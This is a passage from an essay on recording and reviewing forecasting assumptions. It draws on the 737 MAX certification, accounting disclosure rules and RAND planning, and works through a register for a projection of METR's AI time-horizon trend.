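The Ministry of Defence based its plan to sell part of its estate on forecasts whose assumptions proved unachievable, and the expected savings fell by 73% between 2016 and 2021. The National Audit Office concluded that departments must update assumptions when new evidence arrives. Outsiders could rarely help with that, since the auditors found no public information about 45 of the 75 models they looked up.

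### The assumed pilot of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing wrote down its assumptions about how pilots would respond if MCAS, a piece of software on the 737 MAX, activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow memorised procedures, all without needing exceptional skill or strength.

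Largely because of these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which implies reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew, rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification set the safety requirements for the design. Under current Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, so a "catastrophic" classification would rule out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the hazard.

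Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports how Boeing had tested its assumptions. Boeing put pilots in a simulator and made the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this, because it wanted to study the pilots' response whatever the cause.

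On the real flights, the faulty sensor reading also set off a "stick shaker", which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, went through three checklists and landed safely after cutting off the electric trim. On the flight that crashed, the automatic trim pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew kept correcting it. The pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

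The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. Boeing's test left out these alerts, even though the failure itself would trigger them. This does not prove that a better test would have prevented the crashes, because the NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that design, training and the pilots' experience also influence how crews respond.

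Boeing and the FAA could each cite the other's acceptance of this assumption without either having strong evidence for it. FAA guidance told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately. A study by the FAA and the industry had already warned in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the process for validating assumptions about human responses needed improvement. A register might still have made the assumption look very well supported by listing the FAA guidance, its consistent use across all Boeing's models, and its confirmation in a simulator.

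The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for validating assumptions about pilots, then use them to re-examine the assumptions its own guidance allows. A later review by the manufacturers' association, GAMA (2023), covered twelve topics, two of which were assumptions about flight crews and pilots' response times.

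The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a newer version of its guidance on safety assessments, requires applicants who follow it to identify and justify their assumptions and summarise the justification in the safety analysis. They can validate an assumption by experience with similar systems, if they allow for differences in design and conditions. When they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should either build extra caution into the analysis or design, or show that the conclusion hardly depends on it. An engineer must therefore act on any assumption that has a "red" quality rating and a large effect.

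The case suggests that a register should have a field for each assumption's test conditions, which none of the three templates includes. From an entry such as "Pilots respond immediately (simulator, no other alerts)", a reader would have seen where the assumption might fail. AI forecasters have a similar problem with METR's tasks, which are cleaner than most real work, so an entry that reads "validated on benchmarks" should also describe what the benchmarks leave out.

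### Disclosure and audit in company accounts

Company accounts contain many forecasts. For example, the value of an acquired business depends on what that business will earn. Under paragraph 125 of the international accounting standard IAS 1, companies must disclose their assumptions about the future, and other major sources of uncertainty, if these carry a significant risk of a material adjustment to assets or liabilities within the next financial year. IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, and this requirement then moves to paragraph 31A of IAS 8.

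This rule keeps the list short by excluding assumptions that are certain enough or have little effect. A key assumptions check uses a similar test to decide which premises a group should spend time on. But the rule's one-year limit would suit AI forecasts badly, because an assumption about AI research in 2029 could be the weakest part of a projection without affecting any figure for the coming year.

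The standard gives examples of what companies might disclose, including how sensitive a figure is to the assumptions behind it and the range of reasonably possible outcomes. IAS 36 is stricter about goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets acquired. If a reasonably possible change in a key assumption would force a company to write goodwill down, the company must disclose how much the assumption could change before a write-down is needed.

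Suppose a business will earn £10 million next year, its earnings will grow by 2% a year for ever, and the company discounts future earnings at 9%. Then

value = £10 million / (0.09 − 0.02) ≈ £143 million

If the accounts carry the business at £125 million, the margin is £18 million, but it disappears if growth is 1% instead of 2%. Even a reader who knows nothing about valuation can judge whether growth might be that much lower. Forecasters can calculate a similar threshold for METR's trend. Starting from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025, the trend reaches a one-month horizon by mid-2030 unless the doubling time averages more than about 290 days. People can debate that threshold more easily than a "high" sensitivity rating.

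Auditors then have to test the assumptions. Under the auditing standard ISA 540, they can look at what happened after the end of the financial year, examine how managers made the estimate, or develop their own estimate to compare. When they examine the managers' method, they consider whether the significant assumptions are appropriate and consistent with one another and with those used elsewhere in the business. A company that assumes rapid growth when it values a subsidiary, and slow growth when it plans the subsidiary's staffing, will have to explain the difference. A register makes this comparison much easier because both assumptions are in writing.

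Disclosure mainly serves investors and other readers, and a company can comply fully with the disclosure rules while making poor estimates. A wrong estimate also does not prove that the accounts were wrong when published, since the outcome may have depended on unforeseeable events. ISA 540 therefore requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out, partly to look for signs of bias.

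## A worked register for one AI capability projection

The projection is that by the end of June 2028, a publicly available AI system will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer ten working weeks, or 400 hours. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to ten times its latest level and, like METR's tests, measures task length by a newcomer's time. METR could confirm the trend by publishing a 50% horizon of 400 hours, but the projection covers software tasks in general, so it needs an assumption that METR's tests represent them as well as several assumptions about the trend.

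### METR's latest figures

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about one work week when METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026, so the projection starts from 40 hours. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

This starting point is much less certain than the 110 minutes METR measured for o3. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Measuring those times directly would be very expensive because METR usually has about four people attempt each task. A single 400-hour task would take 1,600 hours of skilled work, which is most of a working year. METR will therefore probably rely on estimated task lengths when the projection is checked in 2028.

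Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the tests. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

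Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A register entry should always give the period along with the number, because it is easy to attach a number to the wrong period. For example, Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, but the original paper's figure was 207 days, and four months is close to the pace since 2023.

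### Premises that forecasters have already published

The trend line does not explain why horizons grow. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate a model's horizon, so the exponential appears only when the estimates are plotted against time. A forecaster who extends the trend needs a reason to expect it to continue.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, makes a projection and states its premises. It argues that computing power ("compute") drives AI progress, and that compute can keep growing at its present rate until 2030 as long as investment does. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If this continues, the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of the report, on clusters of chips that cost some $200 billion.

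The report also lists what could break the trend. Investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate tightly, chips or electricity could run short, or AI could automate much of AI research, which would speed progress up. Epoch AI treats progress in algorithms, meaning better methods of training and running models, as closely tied to compute, but calls this a key uncertainty because capabilities could improve faster if compute is not the bottleneck. It also says that extrapolating from benchmarks might be too aggressive, because the benchmarks may not represent the abilities they are supposed to measure, or developers may have fitted their models to them too closely.

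Some of these premises support one another. In Epoch AI's argument, investment buys compute, compute improves capabilities, and investors spend more because they expect valuable capabilities. Disappointing models could likewise lead to smaller budgets and then to slower progress. A forecaster who treats investment and the capability trend as independent risks will misjudge how likely they are to fail together.

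One premise has an expiry date that a reader can calculate. Epoch AI expects training runs to grow by a factor of four to five a year, and the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips by a factor of only 2.3. Training runs can outpace capacity for now because a frontier run uses only about 2.5% of it. But if training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, that share almost doubles each year, so it would pass a quarter after about three and a half years and reach 100% after about five and a half. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a projection to mid-2028 but untenable for one to 2035, and a register can record that limit as a sunset date.

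Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, lists its assumptions in a separate section. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks. The paper assumes that developers will keep working within the current paradigm, that AI capabilities will not stop at the human level, that the timing is uncertain, that AI could accelerate its own development, and that progress will be approximately continuous. "Continuous" means that capabilities will not jump when inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually, though they could still rise very fast over a few months if the inputs did.

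The paper argues for each assumption and explains how it affects the company's safety plans. For example, because the timing is uncertain, the plan favours measures that developers could put in place quickly. A forecaster can borrow this list but will need to add to it. "Timing is uncertain" is a sensible premise for a safety plan, which has to work for both early and late dates, but nobody can calculate a date from it.

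#### A curve that flattens

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) directly challenges the assumption that growth stays exponential. The paper fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth has been slowing since then.

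They also built a model in which a system's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from "reasoning", the technique of training models to work through a problem before they answer. Base ability and the reasoning boost each follow their own S-curve. Base ability rises fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026, after which the horizon levels off unless researchers find another breakthrough of similar size. On this reading, anyone who extends METR's straight line is assuming that new methods will keep arriving in time to replace those that have stopped producing gains.

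The simple S-curve fits the 15 points with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues scored both curves on the horizon itself, where the latest models determine nearly all of the score. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 16² = 256 to the sum of squared errors, whereas missing a four-minute horizon by 100% adds only 16. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters instead of two, and it was scored on the same points it was fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is in-sample and the comparison unfair, and they offer the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

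Later results have gone against both of their fitted curves. A sigmoid is steepest at half its ceiling. METR's horizons were 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so a curve that was steepest between those points in June would have a ceiling of roughly four hours. Eleven days after the paper's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra, and a 95% interval that starts at 5.3 hours.

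The two-part model lasted longer. Its projections are much the same as those of METR's exponential until July 2026, when the seven-month trend reaches eight hours at most. By then base ability is past half of its ceiling and reasoning has just reached half, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold, to below 32 hours. METR's figure in November was about 40 hours. Estimates of such long horizons are uncertain and the test tasks had changed, so this is evidence against the model but does not refute it. A new S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit every result so far, and some S-curve always will while growth continues.

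### The register

The register below uses a base date of December 2027, when the horizon would reach 400 hours if it started at 40 hours and doubled every four months. The ratings are the three used in the key assumptions check. "Direction" shows which way the date moves if the assumption is false. A group maintaining this register would also give each entry an owner and a review date.

| Assumption | Basis | Rating | Effect if false | Direction | Signpost |
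|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Curve shape: growth stays exponential up to 400 hours | Nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale since 2019 | Supported with caveats | A ceiling below 400 hours rules out the target | Later or never, but earlier if growth steepens | Two doublings in a row that each take longer than the one before |
| A2. Doubling time: about four months on average | 3.6 months recently, 4.3 since 2023, 6.5 since 2019 | Supported with caveats | 3.3 months for each month's difference; the projection fails above 5.8 | Either | METR's best horizon is below 95 hours at the end of June 2027 |
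| A3. Investment: spending lets training compute grow four- to fivefold a year | Growth since 2010 and developers' spending plans | Supported with caveats | A slowdown to seven-month doublings from mid-2027 adds 4.5 months | Mostly later | A leading developer cancels a large cluster |
| A4. Algorithmic efficiency: better methods keep arriving at the recent rate | Past breakthroughs, most recently reasoning | Supported with caveats | The same 4.5 months for the same slowdown; a method that doubles the horizon at once saves four | Either | The compute needed for a given horizon stops falling, or drops suddenly |
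| A5. Real work: test tasks represent ordinary software work | Similar improvement on messier test tasks, but large gaps in company data | Unsupported | A constant 33-fold gap adds 20 months | Later | Horizons for companies' internal work double more slowly than METR's |
| A6. Success rate: 50% is high enough for the forecast's users | Easy to measure; the 80% trend is similar | Unsupported | Requiring 80% adds 8 to 10 months | Later | The 50% horizon becomes more than six times the 80% horizon |
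| A7. AI research: AI speeds it up no more than it does already | None; it keeps the calculation simple | Unsupported | Two-month doublings bring the date forward by 6.6 months | Earlier | Independent estimates put progress above three times its 2024–25 rate |
| A8. No external halt: nothing stops frontier training for more than six months | No halt of that length since 2019 | Supported with caveats | Up to one month for each month of halt | Later | The United States or China adopts a binding limit on training |

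The last column shows why exact wording matters. To reach 400 hours by the end of June 2028, the horizon must double at least every 5.8 months on average. At that pace, it would be about 95 hours at the end of June 2027. A lower figure then would not prove the projection wrong, since progress could speed up, but the owner of A2 would have to explain why they expect it to.

#### Real work and the success rate

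A5 is the weakest support for the projection. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though at very different levels, which suggests that the growth is not limited to its software tasks. It also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Both findings could be true, because the first concerns the rate of growth and the second concerns the level of performance.

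Naam's comparison with company data concerns both the level and the rate. The ratio of 33 is between METR-style estimates and OpenAI's internal figures for the same models. Naam also gets a ratio of 133 by comparing OpenAI's figure with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, again at 80% success. That ratio implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. A register entry should specify which comparison it uses, because using 133 instead of 33 adds two more doublings.

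No client has set the 50% success rate in A6 as a ground rule, so somebody must judge whether it suits the forecast's readers. It may suit a programmer who checks every result, but not a company that wants to leave the system alone for ten weeks. METR publishes no horizon for 99% success, so users who need such reliability have no measured figure to start from. Measuring one would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar.

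#### AI research and external halts

The main evidence on A7 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

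METR's doubling time of 3.6 months already includes whatever help AI gave to the researchers who built the latest models, so halving it because AI has doubled the pace of research would count that help twice. A7 therefore concerns only a further speed-up. Greenblatt's doubling times for 2024 and 2025 were 1.7 and 1.2 times as long as the current one, so the horizon trend has sped up by roughly those factors, which overlap with the lower part of METR's range.

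Experiments on single tasks give limited evidence of how much AI speeds up research. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. If such work took up half the time of a research project and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.8) ≈ 1.3 times as fast. The pilot also compares two AI models, so it does not show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

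A7 is probably false, since the AI models that do this work keep improving. It is in the register because a straight trend line cannot represent a self-reinforcing speed-up. Forecasters who want to include one need a different kind of forecasting model, such as the AI Futures Model, which simulates the feedback.

A8 has an unusual weakness, because a forecast that alarms enough people can help bring about the halt that it assumes will not happen. Nguyen and Fithian report that the prospect of slowing AI development became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026, and that METR's chart had earlier helped stir up advocacy for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The projection could still come true on time despite a halt of up to six months, the gap between the base date and the deadline.

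### From a doubling time to a date

If a horizon H doubles every d months, it grows to H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Setting this equal to the target T and solving for t gives

t = d × log₂(T/H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. From 40 to 400 hours is a tenfold rise, and log₂(10) is about 3.3. The date then depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months to a tenfold rise | Date for 400 hours |
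|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Latest figure | 12 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Base case | 13 | December 2027 |
| 4.3 months | METR's estimate since 2023 | 14 | January 2028 |
| 6.5 months | METR's estimate for the whole period | 22 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | Rounded figure from the original paper | 23 | October 2028 |

The projection comes true with any of the first three doubling times and fails with the other two. A reader who doubts it can therefore skip the chart's details and ask whether the faster pace of the past three years will last another year and a half.

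Errors in the starting horizon matter less. If 40 hours is too high or too low by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date moves by log₂(2.3) = 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the base pace. The same systematic error would also affect METR's later measurements, so METR's published horizon could still reach 400 hours on schedule. The tasks would really take people 170 or 920 hours, so only the claim about ten working weeks would be wrong.

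A widening gap between tests and real work changes the doubling time itself. Suppose that METR's horizon doubles every d months and that the ratio between it and the horizon for real work doubles every g months. The doubling time for real work, w, then follows from

1/w = 1/d − 1/g

With d = 4 and g = 12, w is six months. If the gap doubles as fast as METR's horizon, the horizon for real work does not grow. The signpost for A5 is therefore the growth rate of companies' internal horizons.

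### One assumption at a time and several together

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time. The base case is 13.3 months, and a doubling time of seven months adds 10. Requiring 80% success, which cuts horizons to about a fifth, adds 9. A constant 33-fold gap between tests and real work adds 20, if Naam's ratio also holds at 50% success. Adding all three increases to the base case suggests that the worst combination would take about 53 months.

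The correct figure is 75 months. The success rate and the gap change the number of doublings still to go, while the doubling time sets how long each one takes, so their effects multiply. Changing several assumptions together shows this:

| What the system must do | Rise needed | Months at d = 2 | Months at d = 4 | Months at d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on METR's tasks | 10-fold | 7 | 13 | 23 |
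| 80% success on METR's tasks | 50-fold | 11 | 23 | 40 |
| 50% success on real work | 330-fold | 17 | 33 | 59 |
| 80% success on real work | 1,650-fold | 21 | 43 | 75 |

The bottom row runs from August or September 2028 to early 2033. If one person expects AI to accelerate its own development and another expects the current trend to slow down, their dates could be more than four years apart even if they agree about the gap between benchmarks and real work. The acceleration would also bring the hardest target forward almost enough to meet the deadline. A two-month doubling saves 21 months in the bottom row, but changing one assumption at a time would have shown it saving less than seven.

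Four of the twelve combinations meet the deadline of 19 months. The combinations are not equally probable, so a forecaster has to weight them rather than put the projection's probability at one-third.

### Combining probabilities

Let Y be the event that METR reports a 400-hour horizon by the end of June 2028, and let A be the assumption that the horizon keeps doubling about every four months.Suppose, purely for illustration, that A has a probability of 0.7. If A is true, Y has a probability of 0.8, with the remaining 0.2 covering problems such as a halt or METR's inability to measure such long tasks. If A is false, Y has a probability of 0.2. The formula used earlier for month-long AI work then gives

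P(Y) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The projection concerns real work, so the forecaster has to apply the formula again. Let Z be the event that an AI system completes half of all real ten-week software tasks by the deadline. If Z has a probability of 0.4 when METR reports the horizon and 0.05 when it does not, then P(Z) is 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0.38, or about 0.27. With these numbers, a reader who treats METR's horizon as a measure of ordinary work will assign Z a probability of 0.62, more than twice what it should be. Other forecasters will choose different numbers, but they can see which numbers they disagree about.

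#### Why multiplying the assumptions goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of all the assumptions in a finished register to get the probability of the forecast can go wrong in two ways. With six assumptions at 90% each, this calculation gives 0.9⁶, or 53%.

The 53% figure is the chance that all six assumptions hold if they are independent, but assumptions about AI are not independent. A financial crash could cut investment, slow research and lengthen the doubling time all at once. If the six assumptions always fail together, the chance that they all hold is 90%. If no two ever fail together, their six 10% risks add up to 60%, and the chance falls to 40%. Anything between 40% and 90% is consistent with the same six ratings. If four assumptions depend entirely on the same investment boom and the other two are independent, the chance is 0.9³, or 73%.

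The forecast can come true even if an assumption fails, so the probability that all six hold, even when calculated correctly, is not the probability of the forecast. For example, a system could still reach 400 hours before July 2028 if training stopped for three months, or if the doubling time were five months instead of four. Suppose the assumptions are independent, and the forecast has a 95% chance if all six hold and a 50% chance if at least one fails. Its probability is then 0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about 74%, which is 21 points higher than the product of the six assumptions' probabilities.

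In the Washington sniper case, the claim was the whole profile, which was false if any part was false, so it was appropriate to multiply the probabilities of independent parts. Most entries in a register of forecasting assumptions instead support a conclusion that could partly stand without them.

People can also lower the product by splitting assumptions. If a group replaces the single entry on investment with separate ones on finance, chips, electricity and data, each at 90%, its six assumptions become nine and the product falls from 53% to 39%, although nobody has learned anything new. This is a good reason to keep investment and algorithmic efficiency to one row each. The details can go into supporting notes, where the owner can review them without making the forecast look weaker.

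### Looking for accelerators as well as obstacles

A group that asks "what could go wrong?" of every assumption will mostly find reasons for delay. Investors could withdraw, power stations could take too long to build, and benchmarks could overstate what the models can do. These risks deserve attention, but a forecaster who considers only them will push the date later each time the group meets. The register shows how easily this happens, since A3, A5, A6 and A8 all point mainly towards delay and only A7 points clearly towards an earlier date.

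The earlier calculation can show the size of the bias. The 0.3 probability that A fails might consist of 0.25 for slower growth, with a 6% chance of meeting the deadline, and 0.05 for faster growth, with a 90% chance. Together these add 0.015 + 0.045 = 0.06 to P(Y), for a total of 0.62. Faster growth accounts for three-quarters of that 0.06, even though it is much less likely than slower growth. A group that considers only slowdowns will apply the 6% chance to the whole 0.3 and get 0.58. If faster and slower growth were equally likely, the correct total would be 0.70.

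The bias is larger for a forecast of an early date, which may come true only if growth speeds up. At the current doubling time, a 400-hour horizon by June 2027 would be very unlikely, but METR could report one by then if the doubling time fell to two months. A group that never considered acceleration would put the chance near zero.

Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but that month Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. The group should therefore ask of every row both what would bring the date forward and what would delay it. For A3, the date could come forward if a government financed a huge cluster, or slip if lenders refused to fund one. Even an error in A5, which would be expected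 to delay the date, could bring it forward if companies reorganised their work into the self-contained, checkable tasks that AI systems already do well.

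## Reviewing assumptions as new results arrive

A register is useful only if someone acts when new results contradict it. For A2, the assumption that METR's time horizon doubles about every four months, the signpost is a best horizon below 95 hours at the end of June 2027. Suppose METR reports 80 hours on that date. The owner of A2 first confirms that the low figure reflects the AI systems rather than, say, a change in METR's tasks. The group then re-rates the entry, recomputes every result that depends on it and logs the change.

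In this case the horizon has doubled once in just over seven months. To reach 400 hours by the end of June 2028, it has to grow fivefold in a year. That takes 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. At its recent pace, it would reach 400 hours around the end of November 2028, five months late. If growth returned to a doubling every four months, it would get there in April 2028, with less than three months to spare instead of six.

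The probabilities change too. In the earlier illustration, the four-month pace had a 70% chance of continuing. Suppose the group now gives it 30%, and puts the chance of meeting the deadline at 70% with that pace and 10% without it. The chance that METR reports a 400-hour horizon in time is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%, down from 62%. The chance for real ten-week tasks depends on that figure, so it falls from 27% to 15%. The group logs the old numbers beside the new ones, so that anyone who planned around the 62% can see that it is out of date, and why.

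### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a planning method for the US Army, which was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Military planners usually extrapolated current trends to a single most likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) judged that this had been reasonable during the Cold War but was dangerous after the Soviet collapse, when no single future was very likely. In their method, planners identify what an existing plan assumes, which of those assumptions could fail, what signposts would show that they were failing, and what to do about it.

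In a 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar called the assumptions that matter most to a plan "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the planning period. The method concentrates on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

To find events that might overturn the Army's assumptions, the RAND team asked 16 colleagues to imagine that they had heard no news for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before judging whether the Army's concept of operations still suited the world. Their questions showed what they thought might change, such as whether the United Nations had acquired enough military power to enforce sanctions. A group of AI forecasters could do the same exercise for mid-2028. If one of them asked whether lenders still finance bigger clusters of chips, that question would identify a way A3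 could fail.

Good signposts are hard to write. If the UN stepped into one conflict in place of the United States, this would not show that the UN had taken over as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even three of the next four conflicts would not settle the matter. Planners have to judge how many such events amount to a clear sign. They also have to watch for false signals that an opponent might send to deceive them. AI forecasters have a milder version of this problem when a company chooses which test results to publish.

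The method then distinguishes shaping actions, which are meant to keep an assumption true (or to make it fail, if the planners prefer), from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. If you plan to drive an unreliable car to dinner, having it repaired is shaping and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. For the 400-hour projection, one shaping action would be paying for longer test tasks, which would help METR to keep measuring horizons. A company that expects AI to take over ten-week projects in 2028 could hedge by continuing to train junior programmers.

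Royal Dutch/Shell used similar methods when it considered a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet suppliers to 35% of the market. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up and the limit disappeared. They chose as signposts people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues took this story from a book by Peter Schwartz, an advocate of scenario planning, so it illustrates the approach well but is weak evidence of how often it works.

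Planners cannot take every action at once, so they ask how soon the assumption might fail, how much warning they would get, and how long the action needs to take effect. They can wait if the warning would come early enough for the action to work in time, but otherwise they should consider acting now. For example, an agency that needs 18 months to set up tests for AI systems with 400-hour horizons cannot wait for a signpost, because the projection's base date is only 13 months away.

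In a numerical projection, the effects of several failed assumptions can multiply, as they do in the 400-hour projection, so it would be a mistake to examine the failure of each assumption separately, as Dewar and colleagues recommend. Eight assumptions can fail in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations. Nobody can write 255 useful scenarios, but a computer can calculate all of them in moments, and the group can then write scenarios for the few that matter most.

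There is little direct evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues accept that following a single plan proves nothing unless a competing plan runs alongside it, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback to hear this in late 2000, but agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, though Dewar says it was at least not entirely surprised.

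### What old forecasts got wrong

Much of the historical case for reviewing assumptions comes from the political scientist William Ascher. In *Forecasting* (1978), he examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, and found that their accuracy depended more on their core assumptions than on their method. He also named "assumption drag", the continued use of assumptions after data have contradicted them.

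Researchers have since found assumption drag in several fields. Light (1985), in *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, lists four reasons forecasts for the American pension system went wrong: assumption drag, technique, politics, and the social and economic environment. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) criticises the US Department of Transportation for repeating biased forecasts, and treats the repetition as a worse fault than the original error.

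Forecasters who keep up with the data can still go wrong if they mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) gives an example from Denmark, where two oil crises and the policies that followed held traffic down in the 1970s. Traffic forecasters took this for a trend and adjusted their models to it. They kept the new assumptions for too long, and their forecasts were wrong when the effects wore off in the 1980s and traffic boomed.

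*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) looks back at forecasts of US energy use in 2000. Actual use was 103 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules).

| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963, medium projection | 141 exajoules | 37% too high |
| Dupree and West, last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 exajoules | 95% too high |
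| Dupree, revised by 1975 | 172 exajoules | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 exajoules | 63% too high |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would keep growing in step with the economy, at 3.6% a year, roughly its rate over the previous two decades. The embargo broke that link by leading Americans to use energy more efficiently. Dupree then reviewed the forecast and lowered it by 29 exajoules, which removed only 30% of the error. The prompt review helped, but two years after the embargo it was still hard to tell how far energy use would depart from the old trend.

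In their forecast, Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil at about $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Both were close to the actual prices in 2000, so a review of these assumptions would have found nothing wrong. The error was in the model's structure, which did not properly allow for price rises leading people to invent more efficient technology. An AI register should therefore include assumptions about how inputs turn into capabilities, which people forget to list, as well as assumptions about the inputs themselves.

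A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. The 1963 projection of energy use by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and more slowly after the embargo. Anyone who had checked only the 1980 total would have kept the assumptions, and by 2000 the projection was 37% too high. Reviewers should therefore check the entries even when the overall forecast has been accurate so far.

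Craig and colleagues also describe a multimillion-dollar energy study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced its results almost exactly using a hand calculator and some of its main input assumptions, which showed that years of modelling had added very little to those assumptions. Craig and colleagues recommend recording every assumption in a form others can evaluate and reuse.

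More recently, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected German GDP forecasts from several institutions, together with the assumptions behind them. More than 75% of the squared forecast errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. An unexpected recession can upset both at once, so this figure doesn't show how much of the error the assumptions caused. A better guide is their estimate that perfectly accurate assumptions would have reduced the typical error from 1.52% to 1.13%, or by about a quarter. No review could achieve all of that reduction, because forecasters never know the true values in advance.

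These studies show that assumptions matter, but not that routinely reviewing them would have made the forecasts much better. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, adds that track records are a limited guide, because a method can work well in one period and badly in the next. Forecasts can also change what they predict. If warnings about rising energy use encouraged Americans to save energy, part of the apparent error arose because the warnings worked.

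### The AI Futures Model

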